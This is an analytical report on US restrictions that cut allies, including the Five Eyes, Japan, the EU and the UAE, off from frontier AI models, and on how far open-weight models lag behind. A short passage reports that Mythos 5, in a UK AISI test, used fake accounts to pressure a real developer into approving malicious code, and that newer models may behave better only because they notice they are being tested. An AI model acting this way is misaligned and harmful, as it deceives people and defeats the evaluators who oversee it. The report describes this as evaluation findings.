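Belonging to the Five Eyes does not secure access to frontier models. The June ban cut off Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same night as everyone else, and Britain asked for an exemption without success. Britain does have one advantage, because American developers usually let its AI Security Institute (AISI) test new models before launch. In September the White House reportedly asked the developers to stop, and it did not reverse its position until October.

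### Britain's request for an exemption

Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his government lobby the White House over the weekend after the order. By Monday 15 June, the government was seeking an exemption for the whole country, according to Ingham (2026) in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one.

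Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), a conservative site's summary of a New York Post report, gives the fullest account of the American reasoning. Starmer wanted British citizens and companies to regain access to the models, and raised this at the G7 summit in Évian. An unnamed administration official told the Post that exempting another country would go against the purpose of the restrictions and be "completely illogical". The official added, "It's America making sure the technology is protected."

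If the ban was meant to take both models offline for everybody, as one US official told Axios Lutnick wanted, then an exemption was illogical. By that weekend American customers had no access either, so Starmer was asking for something that Americans did not have.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that the aim was to keep the models from hostile military intelligence services. If that was the aim, a narrower exemption would have been consistent with it. Britain could have named the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AISI and a few banks, and Anthropic could have checked each one. Lutnick granted a similar exemption to more than 100 American institutions on 26 June. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes them as "trusted" American firms. A request on behalf of every British citizen and company was much easier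 to refuse than a short list would have been. It is unclear whether British officials ever offered one.

Ministers said very little in public. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June in which the minister told peers that the government was "in touch with the US Government". When one peer asked whether Britain had sought an assurance that Washington would lift the ban once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, the minister replied that it was not for her to discuss American decisions on export controls. Another peer saw "no sinister or hidden agenda", since American companies had lost access to the models too.

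A week later a peer asked what talks Britain had held with other countries to keep reliable access to important AI. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026), the minister answered with Britain's plans for its own AI industry and mentioned no talks.

The contact between the two governments is on the record, but the accounts of the request and the refusal come from unnamed sources. Those accounts are still easy to believe, because the Telegraph and the Post each had their own source and no British exemption ever appeared.

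### Australia, Canada and New Zealand

The order made no distinction between allies, so Canada, Australia and New Zealand lost the same access as Britain. The German broadcaster DW, citing the New York Times, reported that the order could even stop Anthropic's own employees in Canada or Britain from using the models. The order also cut off Canadian developers at Legion LegalTech, the company that sued.

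It is unclear whether Australia, Canada or New Zealand asked for their own exemptions. All three signed two joint texts on frontier AI with the United States that summer.

The first, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), came from the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies on 22 June, ten days into the ban. The signatories were Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for Britain, and, for the United States, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and David Imbordino of the National Security Agency. They warned business leaders that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They wrote that attackers were already using AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same.

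That advice was awkward for an Australian bank that had just lost access to the best defensive model because of an American order, although American defenders were also without Mythos 5 that day. Most of what the agencies recommended, however, does not require a frontier model. They told organisations to patch faster, retire unsupported systems, take unnecessary systems off the internet, tighten login security and rehearse for a breach, and they admitted that "these actions are not new".

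In their statement, the agencies called their partnership "deep and transparent" and wrote that "the way we share cyber threat information is critical to our collective security". This commitment covers information about threats, but the agencies did not promise members the use of one another's models. An Australian official could therefore expect an American warning about an attack that a new model makes possible, and still be unable to use the model to look for the same weakness in Australian systems.

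The members' announcements focus on the danger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) told Australian leaders that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, and listed financial loss, exposed data and regulatory penalties among the possible results. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, attributed the change in risk to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale".

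### The ministers' promise of "timely access"

The second text, from the Five Country Ministerial (2026), comes closer to a promise about models. At this meeting in Sydney on 25 and 26 August, home affairs, interior and security ministers from the same five countries committed to working more closely with industry, including by enabling "timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security".

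An Australian diplomat could quote that sentence in Washington, since an American representative had agreed to it, but it would be hard to hold anyone to it. The ministers did not specify who would get the access or what "timely" means, and they made the promise as part of a broader one about collaborating with companies. The phrase "secure innovation" also appears in Trump's June executive order, which does not mention allies.

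Another problem is that the promise came from a meeting of home affairs and security ministers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who imposed the June ban, would not normally attend these meetings, and neither would the National Cyber Director, whose office reportedly made the September request about AISI.

The ministers also discussed national AI emergency exercises and which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny. If they agreed on those characteristics, members would at least know in advance which models the United States was likely to restrict.

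Britain published its copy of the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) on 28 August. Twelve days later, the press reported that AISI had not received Anthropic's newest model.

### What each side gets from joint testing

AISI gets early access through voluntary arrangements with developers, and that access has never depended on the Five Eyes. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they were working with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test and strengthen their safeguards. A month earlier, AISI had written that developers were giving it deep access to their systems.

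AISI's skilled testers attack the developer's model and report what they find, so the developer can fix problems before launch and Britain gets advance notice. The minister told the Lords on 16 June that few other organisations had been able to examine the two models before launch, and that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on how to respond to the risks, particularly those from Mythos.

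If AISI has to wait until a model is on general sale, British companies get that advice only after attackers can use the model. If the model never goes on general sale abroad, as with Mythos, AISI may not get to examine it at all.

The United States would lose less from a break, because it has CAISI and the National Security Agency. According to Stan, it would still lose a second opinion from AISI, which Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. CAISI thought AISI worth working with in July, when they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

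A July test of Mythos 5 shows what a second opinion can add. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts how, during an AISI evaluation, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. Because both investigated, the public also knows that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training may explain the improvement, or the newer models may have been more aware that they were being tested, in which case the improvement could disappear in real use.

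AISI cannot act on what it finds. One peer complained in the June debate that AISI had found ways past the guardrails before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted a law letting AISI delay or prevent launches in Britain, but the minister defended the existing approach. Such a law would give AISI more leverage over a developer that wanted British customers. It would be less useful if the developer was willing to cooperate and the White House was not, because the company would then face conflicting demands from two governments.

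### How AISI lost early access

Reports first emerged on 9 September that Anthropic had left AISI out of the tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI had never been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model before.

At that point the decision appeared to be Anthropic's own. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had "declined" to submit the model. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the same agency had caught Mythos 5 using fake identities in July, though Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings.

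A different explanation appeared on 24 September, two days after Trump met Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Stan, a senior administration official explained the request to Politico by saying "Because they're American companies" and called it standing policy for all new frontier models. The official also said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners.

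The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) adds a more political motive, citing Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. It also says Anthropic excluded AISI after the White House request. The press reported the two events in the opposite order, but officials may have made the request some time before Politico learned of it.

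The request seems the most likely explanation for the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add others. The request also covered OpenAI, which had no reason to resent AISI's findings about Claude. But Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and nobody has confirmed on the record that the request caused the exclusion.

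Anthropic's announcement shows that the launch was limited to American organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that his institute lacked access. The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed officials, but a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. That evidence is decent because officials from two governments gave the same account.

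The evidence that the request was made is stronger than the reasons given for it. Securing American systems first makes some sense, since a model that finds flaws is most useful to defenders who have it before attackers do. But AISI could test a model at the same time as CAISI without delaying American patches, and much of the software is the same in both countries, so a British discovery can protect American users. Giving another organisation access does add some risk of a leak, but the official's quoted reasons included no complaint about AISI's security.

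The claim of a consistent policy is also doubtful. AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June, which fits the policy only if American agencies had finished with them first. The executive order does give the US government a head start over other trusted partners, but American organisations outside the government were also using Mythos 5.1 while the British state's testers at AISI were still waiting for it.

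### The reversal, and what AISI has received since

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had backed down. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the next day that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight over the government's next move, which was to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI.

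The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. The reports of 11 and 12 October all rely on The Telegraph, so they do not confirm one another. The Telegraph also described only a permission, so a developer can still decide not to send a model.

Since then AISI has clearly had access to strong American models. Its Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. That supports The Telegraph's story, at least for OpenAI. It is less clear whether AISI had pre-launch access to either model, the kind of access the White House had asked developers to withhold. AISI's access to Anthropic's models is harder to judge. Its October findings on the fake accounts compared Mythos 5 with newer Claude models, so it had used some of those, but possibly only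 after their release.

### Earlier access, faster repair, or neither?

If membership counted for much, the other four members should have got models before other allies, or got them back sooner. They mostly did neither:

| | American organisations | Other Five Eyes members | Allies outside the Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 after the ban | 1 July | 1 July | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 after the ban | More than 100 from 26 June | AISI testing it in July; no date given for other users | No date given |
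| GPT-5.6 preview | About 20 from 26 June | Global expansion by 8 July | Global expansion by 8 July |
| Mythos 5.1 at launch | A limited set | None, AISI included | None |

Britain is the partial exception on both counts. AISI saw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch, and it was testing Mythos 5 again in July while the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos. When the White House closed off early testing, Britain reportedly got it reopened about a month after the closure was first reported.

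I would not put this down to the Five Eyes, and neither should an Australian minister.

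## What does this mean for allies further down the list?

Allies outside the Five Eyes can expect to wait for the newest American models and to accept conditions when they get them. Their place in the queue is hard to predict because Washington now decides case by case. It has published a ranking of countries only once, in January 2025, and it withdrew that ranking four months later.

### The three tiers of January 2025

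The ranking was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's framework for exporting AI chips and model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) named eighteen favoured partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bottom tier was China, Macau and the other places under an American arms embargo. Every other country, including India, was in the middle tier.

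BIS said it chose partners whose governments had measures to stop advanced technology leaking to others and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A military alliance with the United States was neither necessary nor sufficient for inclusion. Ireland is neutral and Taiwan has no defence treaty with Washington, yet both made the list. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, did not. Israel and every country that has joined the European Union since 2004 were also left out, according to Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis for the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM).

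Each middle-tier country had a limit on the computing power it could import up to the end of 2027. The White House put this at about 50,000 advanced chips, which is half of one large training cluster. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would refuse further licences. There were some ways round the limit:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count.
- A government that brought its export controls and technology security into line with Washington's could double its limit.
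- A company that passed American security vetting could get its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 chips in a given country by 2027.

Even for the vetted companies, BIS set the allowance at clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind those it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

The rule created a new control on model weights, 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. An Australian company that met certain security standards could receive such weights without a licence. If a Polish company applied for one, BIS would presume that it should refuse, because a single leak could spread the weights worldwide permanently. The control also covered weights that foreigners had trained on chips subject to American rules, so a French developer with a large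 enough model could have needed American permission to send its weights to a company in Warsaw.

| | Chips | Closed weights above the threshold | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No national limit, but buyers had to certify how they would use large orders | No licence needed if the recipient met security standards | No new limits |
| Poland | About 50,000 by the end of 2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement | Presumption of refusal | No new limits |
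| India | Same as Poland | Same as Poland | No new limits |
| China | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal | No new limits |

The control on weights did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less capable than the best open one. As open models improved, fewer closed models would have needed a licence.

BIS deliberately left hosted access unrestricted, arguing that foreigners could get the benefits of the best models over the internet while the weights stayed somewhere secure. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off hosted access to two models, with no exemption for the eighteen partners. The 2025 rule would have left that access open even to Poland and India.

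### Why the middle tier objected

Poland complained within days. On 15 January 2025 a deputy foreign minister raised the matter with the American ambassador, who promised further consultations (Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting*, 2025). The Polish embassy in Washington asked why Poland was in the second tier (PAP, *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*). Three Polish technology associations called the decision "an unpleasant surprise" and asked for Poland to be placed in the first tier (Polish Information Technology Society, *Letter to the United States Embassy*, 2025).

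The limits would have done little immediate damage. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish digital affairs official, did not expect them to halt Polish AI work in the short term. PISM also expected little effect on Poland at first, but worried about the country's later ability to develop advanced models. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) relayed Polish industry experts' warning for Washington that countries unable to buy enough American chips might turn to Chinese suppliers.

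The rule also split the European Union, placing ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle tier. The European Commission responded that the EU should be an "economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" (Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries*, 2025). Members of the European Parliament objected that the division threatened the single market (European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips*, 2025).

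Goods are supposed to move freely inside the EU, but a German company buying chips under the partner exemption had to certify that it would not pass them on to a Polish company without American permission. It also had to certify that it would not rent a Polish company enough computing power to train a model above the weights threshold. A Polish company that opened a data centre in Berlin could not use the exemption, because BIS looked at where a company had its headquarters as well as where it put the chips.

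On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration dropped the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The Poles had made much the same complaint, but it is hard to tell how much that mattered, because the announcement put the harm to American innovation and the burden on companies first. American chip companies had also warned that the limits would hurt them, according to *U.S. Moves to Expand AI Export Restrictions*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

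### Is a published ranking better for allies?

A published ranking, while it lasts, is more predictable for allies than access to Mythos, because no ally can look up its chances of getting the next version. In January 2025, a Polish data-centre company could read how many chips it might get in 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the three-year schedule partly for that predictability. According to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS also set up a public page to show how much of each country's allowance was left.

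But the schedule depended on the support of the administration in power. A company that had planned three years of purchases around the rule would have had to start again after four months. The text stayed in the federal code, unenforced, for more than a year. As late as August 2026, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the online version of the code, still included the exemption for the favoured partners.

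This left some exporters unsure whether the government had also stopped enforcing a 2023 requirement for a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever those companies operate. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that the 2023 requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. So a Chinese company's subsidiary in Warsaw still needed a licence, although the limit on Poland itself had gone.

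A published ranking is also easier to contest. Poland knew which tier it was in and what the criteria were, so it could argue that it met them. The official docket records 67 public comments on the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)). Poland's talks with the new administration were due to run until mid-May, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). The rule did not explain how each country had scored, so the embassy had to ask, but it knew a decision had been made. A Polish bank left off a list for Mythos in 2026 might not know that anyone had considered it.

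Case-by-case approval can help a middle-tier country because no rule fixes its place in advance. An ally can improve its position quickly if it has something to offer or a minister whom American officials will see. That tends to favour large economies, so a small country like Estonia would probably do better with a list it could argue against than with a system that depends on access to the US Treasury Secretary.

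### How Japan got Mythos and lost it

Japan had that access. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations, mostly American, access to the model. Japan's three largest banks wanted access too, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the country's response to the model a "race against time", according to Adnkronos' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*.

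Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama raised the matter with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told her on 12 May that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Three weeks later, on 2 June, Katayama announced that the government and several financial institutions were among about 150 new participants worldwide (Adnkronos' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)). The next morning she reminded reporters of her agreement with Bessent and his two-week estimate, according to the transcript in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

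This happened before any formal restriction on exporting Mythos. Anthropic chose the participants, at least officially, but Japan got in through an agreement between two finance ministers. While Japanese banks waited, they also got a cyber-capable model from OpenAI. That access also followed talks between the two governments, and European companies had received similar access first, according to *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model Japan's finance minister says*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

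The American order arrived ten days after Katayama's announcement. She asked Washington to explain the suspension, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). According to another Financial Services Agency transcript, a journalist at her 16 June press conference said she had posted that the two ministries' understanding had not changed. The journalist also said that the Japanese government and some banks could currently use the technology. Some Japanese users may therefore have kept the older Mythos Preview, although a journalist's question is weak evidence for that.

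Katayama's agreement with Bessent could get Japanese banks onto a list, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from cutting them off. Bessent does not run export controls, and the Commerce Department did not have to consult him.

Japan then looked for help elsewhere. On the Tuesday after the ban, the technology group SoftBank launched a service to find and patch security flaws through its joint venture with OpenAI, whose models the ban did not cover (Zawya's *SoftBank launches cybersecurity product based on OpenAI models*). A draft revision of the government's AI plan that month called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Japan also held its first high-level AI talks with France in June. In July Takaichi agreed with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, to deepen cooperation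 on data centres and chips, though the framework for the talks with India began in April, before the ban. South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) describes Japan's aim as relying less on the leading American and Chinese companies.

By November Japan planned to make a more modest request, for early access to the software flaws that American AI companies find, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. An American company can share a list of flaws more easily than a model that could find thousands more. A Japanese bank can use the list to patch those flaws, but it still needs a model to look for flaws in software it wrote itself.

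### France, the Commission and South Korea

President Emmanuel Macron of France was blunter than the Japanese. At the G7 summit in June, he called the American order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI, but he criticised the limits as a "bad thing" and called the reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wanted a solution that was not "discriminatory against partners". Both statements appear in *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), which Dominican Republic Post reprinted from Al Jazeera.

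Macron and Regnier accepted that the models could be dangerous, but they objected that Washington had responded to a shared danger by treating allies like everyone else. The order also applied to Britain and Australia, so Europe could hardly claim that it had been treated worse than America's closest intelligence partners.

The Commission kept negotiating. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. The Commission may have hoped that helping with supply chains would earn goodwill, but the EU was still waiting for Mythos a week later, when Regnier told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation" in the planned technology talks with Washington. If American officials wanted softer AI rules in exchange for models, the Commission was refusing in advance.

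South Korea's government does not appear to have protested in the same way. The best-documented Korean episode came before the ban, when officials worried about a South Korean telecoms company that Anthropic had admitted to its programme. South Korea had been one of the eighteen favoured partners in 2025, and its companies could have bought chips without a national limit, but that status would not have protected an individual company that American officials distrusted.

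### From the Ankara summit to NATO's own access

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the ban ended. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Mythos, and other European members were impatient. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the argument over access to take place in the corridors because the official agenda would barely mention it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries, provided they moved first. Estonia, which has a long border with Russia, was a middle-tier country in the 2025 rule.

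In November OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). That month NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help.

OpenAI's arrangement with NATO may be the best news of the year for lower-ranked allies. NATO has 32 members, several of which the Biden administration had put in the middle tier, and an Estonian or Polish officer working for the alliance may be able to use a tool that their own government could not get. An Estonian hospital may still be unable to use it, because a grant to NATO helps protect NATO's networks, while members' power stations and banks mostly depend on national authorities and private owners. OpenAI is also an American company, so the US government could presumably stop this arrangement as it stopped Anthropic's.

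### What late access costs

The most obvious effect is a shorter head start. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A bank that gets a new closed model on the day of its release therefore has about that long to find flaws in its own systems before attackers can download something comparable. If the bank has to wait two months for the model, it has two to five months left, and if it has to wait six, it has one month at best and may have none.

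Those figures are rough, and attackers don't always have to wait for an open model, since some buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers. On the other hand, a foreign bank benefits when American companies use Mythos to find holes in widely used software, such as a web browser, because the patches protect the bank too. The delay matters most for software that only the bank uses, such as its own payment system, because no other defender will search it for holes.

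Woodward and Rogoyski call this exposure "prospective rather than immediate" because basic failings still account for most successful intrusions, but they expect the exposure to grow as models improve.

Lost productivity is harder to measure, and so far it has probably been small. Suppose a new model makes a programmer 5 percent more productive than the previous one did. A company that waits two working weeks for it, about as long as the GPT-5.6 preview, loses half a day of work per programmer. A company that waits a year loses about eleven days, while its American competitors use the new model throughout. The 5 percent is only an illustration, because the real gain from each new model varies a great deal by task.

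Uncertainty about access is itself a problem, because a company that might lose a model overnight has reason to avoid building its work around it, or to pay for a second supplier it would otherwise not need. A delay known in advance is easier to plan around than a shutdown on a Friday night. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the businesses and governments in allied countries that lost access in June had no contractual remedy.

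Finally, a state may get access only on conditions. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will give different countries different versions of the same models, some with weaker capabilities or closer monitoring. It compares this with arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself. But the provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery.

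### The United Arab Emirates' terms

The United Arab Emirates shows what such conditions can look like, although its main deals have so far been about chips. It is a rich American security partner with close commercial ties to China, so American officials have worried that chips sold there might help Chinese companies. Sales of advanced chips to the country have required American licences since October 2023.

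Under the 2025 rule, the Emirates would have been in the middle tier with Poland, and the requirements for getting more chips were public. Its government could have doubled the national limit by aligning its controls with Washington's. An Emirati company could have applied for vetted status by meeting an American government standard for cloud security, checking its staff and suppliers, and disclosing its dealings with the Chinese government and military.

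The Trump administration negotiated directly instead. On 15 May 2025, two days after his administration dropped the rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the announcement of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus that the Emirati company G42 would build with American partners. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to Washington's, prevent the diversion of American technology, and invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. G42 had already begun to phase out Chinese hardware.

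In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each of those is considerably more powerful than the chips that the Biden White House had in mind when it limited a whole middle-tier country to 50,000. (The old rule would eventually have allowed a vetted company far more than 35,000, so the Emirates did not clearly get a better deal in numbers.)

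The security conditions are fairly reasonable. If American officials fear that chips will leak to China, it makes sense to ask who can enter a data centre and who is renting its computers. But the promise to invest in American data centres does nothing to stop a leak. It is closer to a price for access, and Poland would struggle to pay it.

The Emirates' money also bought less influence over models than over chips. The June 2026 ban covered Emirati users of Fable 5 along with everyone else. In July, Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister, asked for trusted partners to be included in the process. The earlier deals had evidently not given his country a say in it. Computers in Abu Dhabi can run any model whose weights are stored there, but Anthropic owns the weights of Fable 5.

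### If the Five Eyes are refused, will everyone else be?

When Washington has withheld the newest models from its closest allies, it has mostly withheld them from allies further down the list too. If it refuses access because Americans should come first, that reason applies as much to Japan as to Australia. The June ban excluded every foreign country, and Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at launch. There does not seem to be a public case in which a state outside the Five Eyes got a frontier model while Washington was withholding it from all four other members.

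The inference is weaker once some foreigners are getting access, because Five Eyes membership does not determine who gets it first. The 2025 rule put the four members other than the United States in the same tier as Norway and South Korea. In 2026 Japan negotiated its banks' entry into Anthropic's programme, and European companies got an OpenAI model before Japanese banks did, although several European countries had ranked below Japan in 2025. It is unclear whether any bank in New Zealand had either model by then.

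A refusal can also be temporary for one ally and last longer for others. In October Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country would keep its early access to American models for safety testing, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Until then, the American reversal had been reported only anonymously. Britain has a testing institute that developers want to work with, and Poland has none of the same standing. Poland therefore can't infer much from an early British refusal about when Britain will regain access, or from a later British success about its own chances.

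The location of an employer's headquarters can matter more than a user's country, as it did in the GPT-5.6 preview. The 2025 rule had a similar effect for model weights. A German company could have kept controlled weights in a secure data centre in Poland without a licence, but a Polish company could not have.

Money and electricity have helped the Gulf states get chips, because American companies need places to build large data centres and someone to pay for them. New Zealand is a closer ally than the Emirates but cannot offer anything on that scale. But it doesn't need to bargain for chips in the same way, because it was in the top tier and has had no comparable licence requirement.

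The Netherlands and Taiwan have the most leverage in theory, because either could slow the American AI industry. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips. But using this leverage would be very risky for Taiwan, which relies on American support against China. ASML's machines also contain American technology, which gives Washington some control over them. Chicago Policy Review adds that the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the more pressure it faces to build a replacement at home. Neither government appears to have used its position to demand access to a frontier model.

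## How good are the models an excluded state could fall back on?

An excluded state can download a model that is about three months behind the best public ones in general ability and probably about six months behind in hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. It outscores Claude Fable 5, the public model that the United States withheld from foreigners in June, but American developers have released stronger models since.

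A state that loses access to one American model can fall back on other American models as well as Chinese ones. In June, foreign customers kept access to Claude Opus 4.8 and everything OpenAI sold. But the US government could cut off those models in the same way, so an open-weight model running on computers outside American control is a more dependable fallback.

### How researchers calculate the lag

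The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, find the first public closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

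The lag grows daily and shrinks only when somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It varies a lot between releases. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its 2024 release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with its estimate of around three months the previous October, listed in *Open-weight models*.

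A lag in months can be converted into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete, using figures from Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source software, estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and finds that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as the best open one can. If the closed model manages work that takes a person twelve hours, the open one manages about seven hours' worth. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, which would close the gap if it lasted, but Epoch AI's averages don't yet show the gap narrowing.

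How well open models compare also depends on the test. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, on a different Artificial Analysis index, the model launched behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. *How far behind are open models?*, however, compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A government's own work is more like a private test, so the government should probably plan for the longer lag.

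*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well in cyber security as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the gap at four to seven months by matching two older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models of similar ability. The ranges overlap and the tests differ, so the two estimates don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

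Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That estimate now looks slightly too long. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in April.

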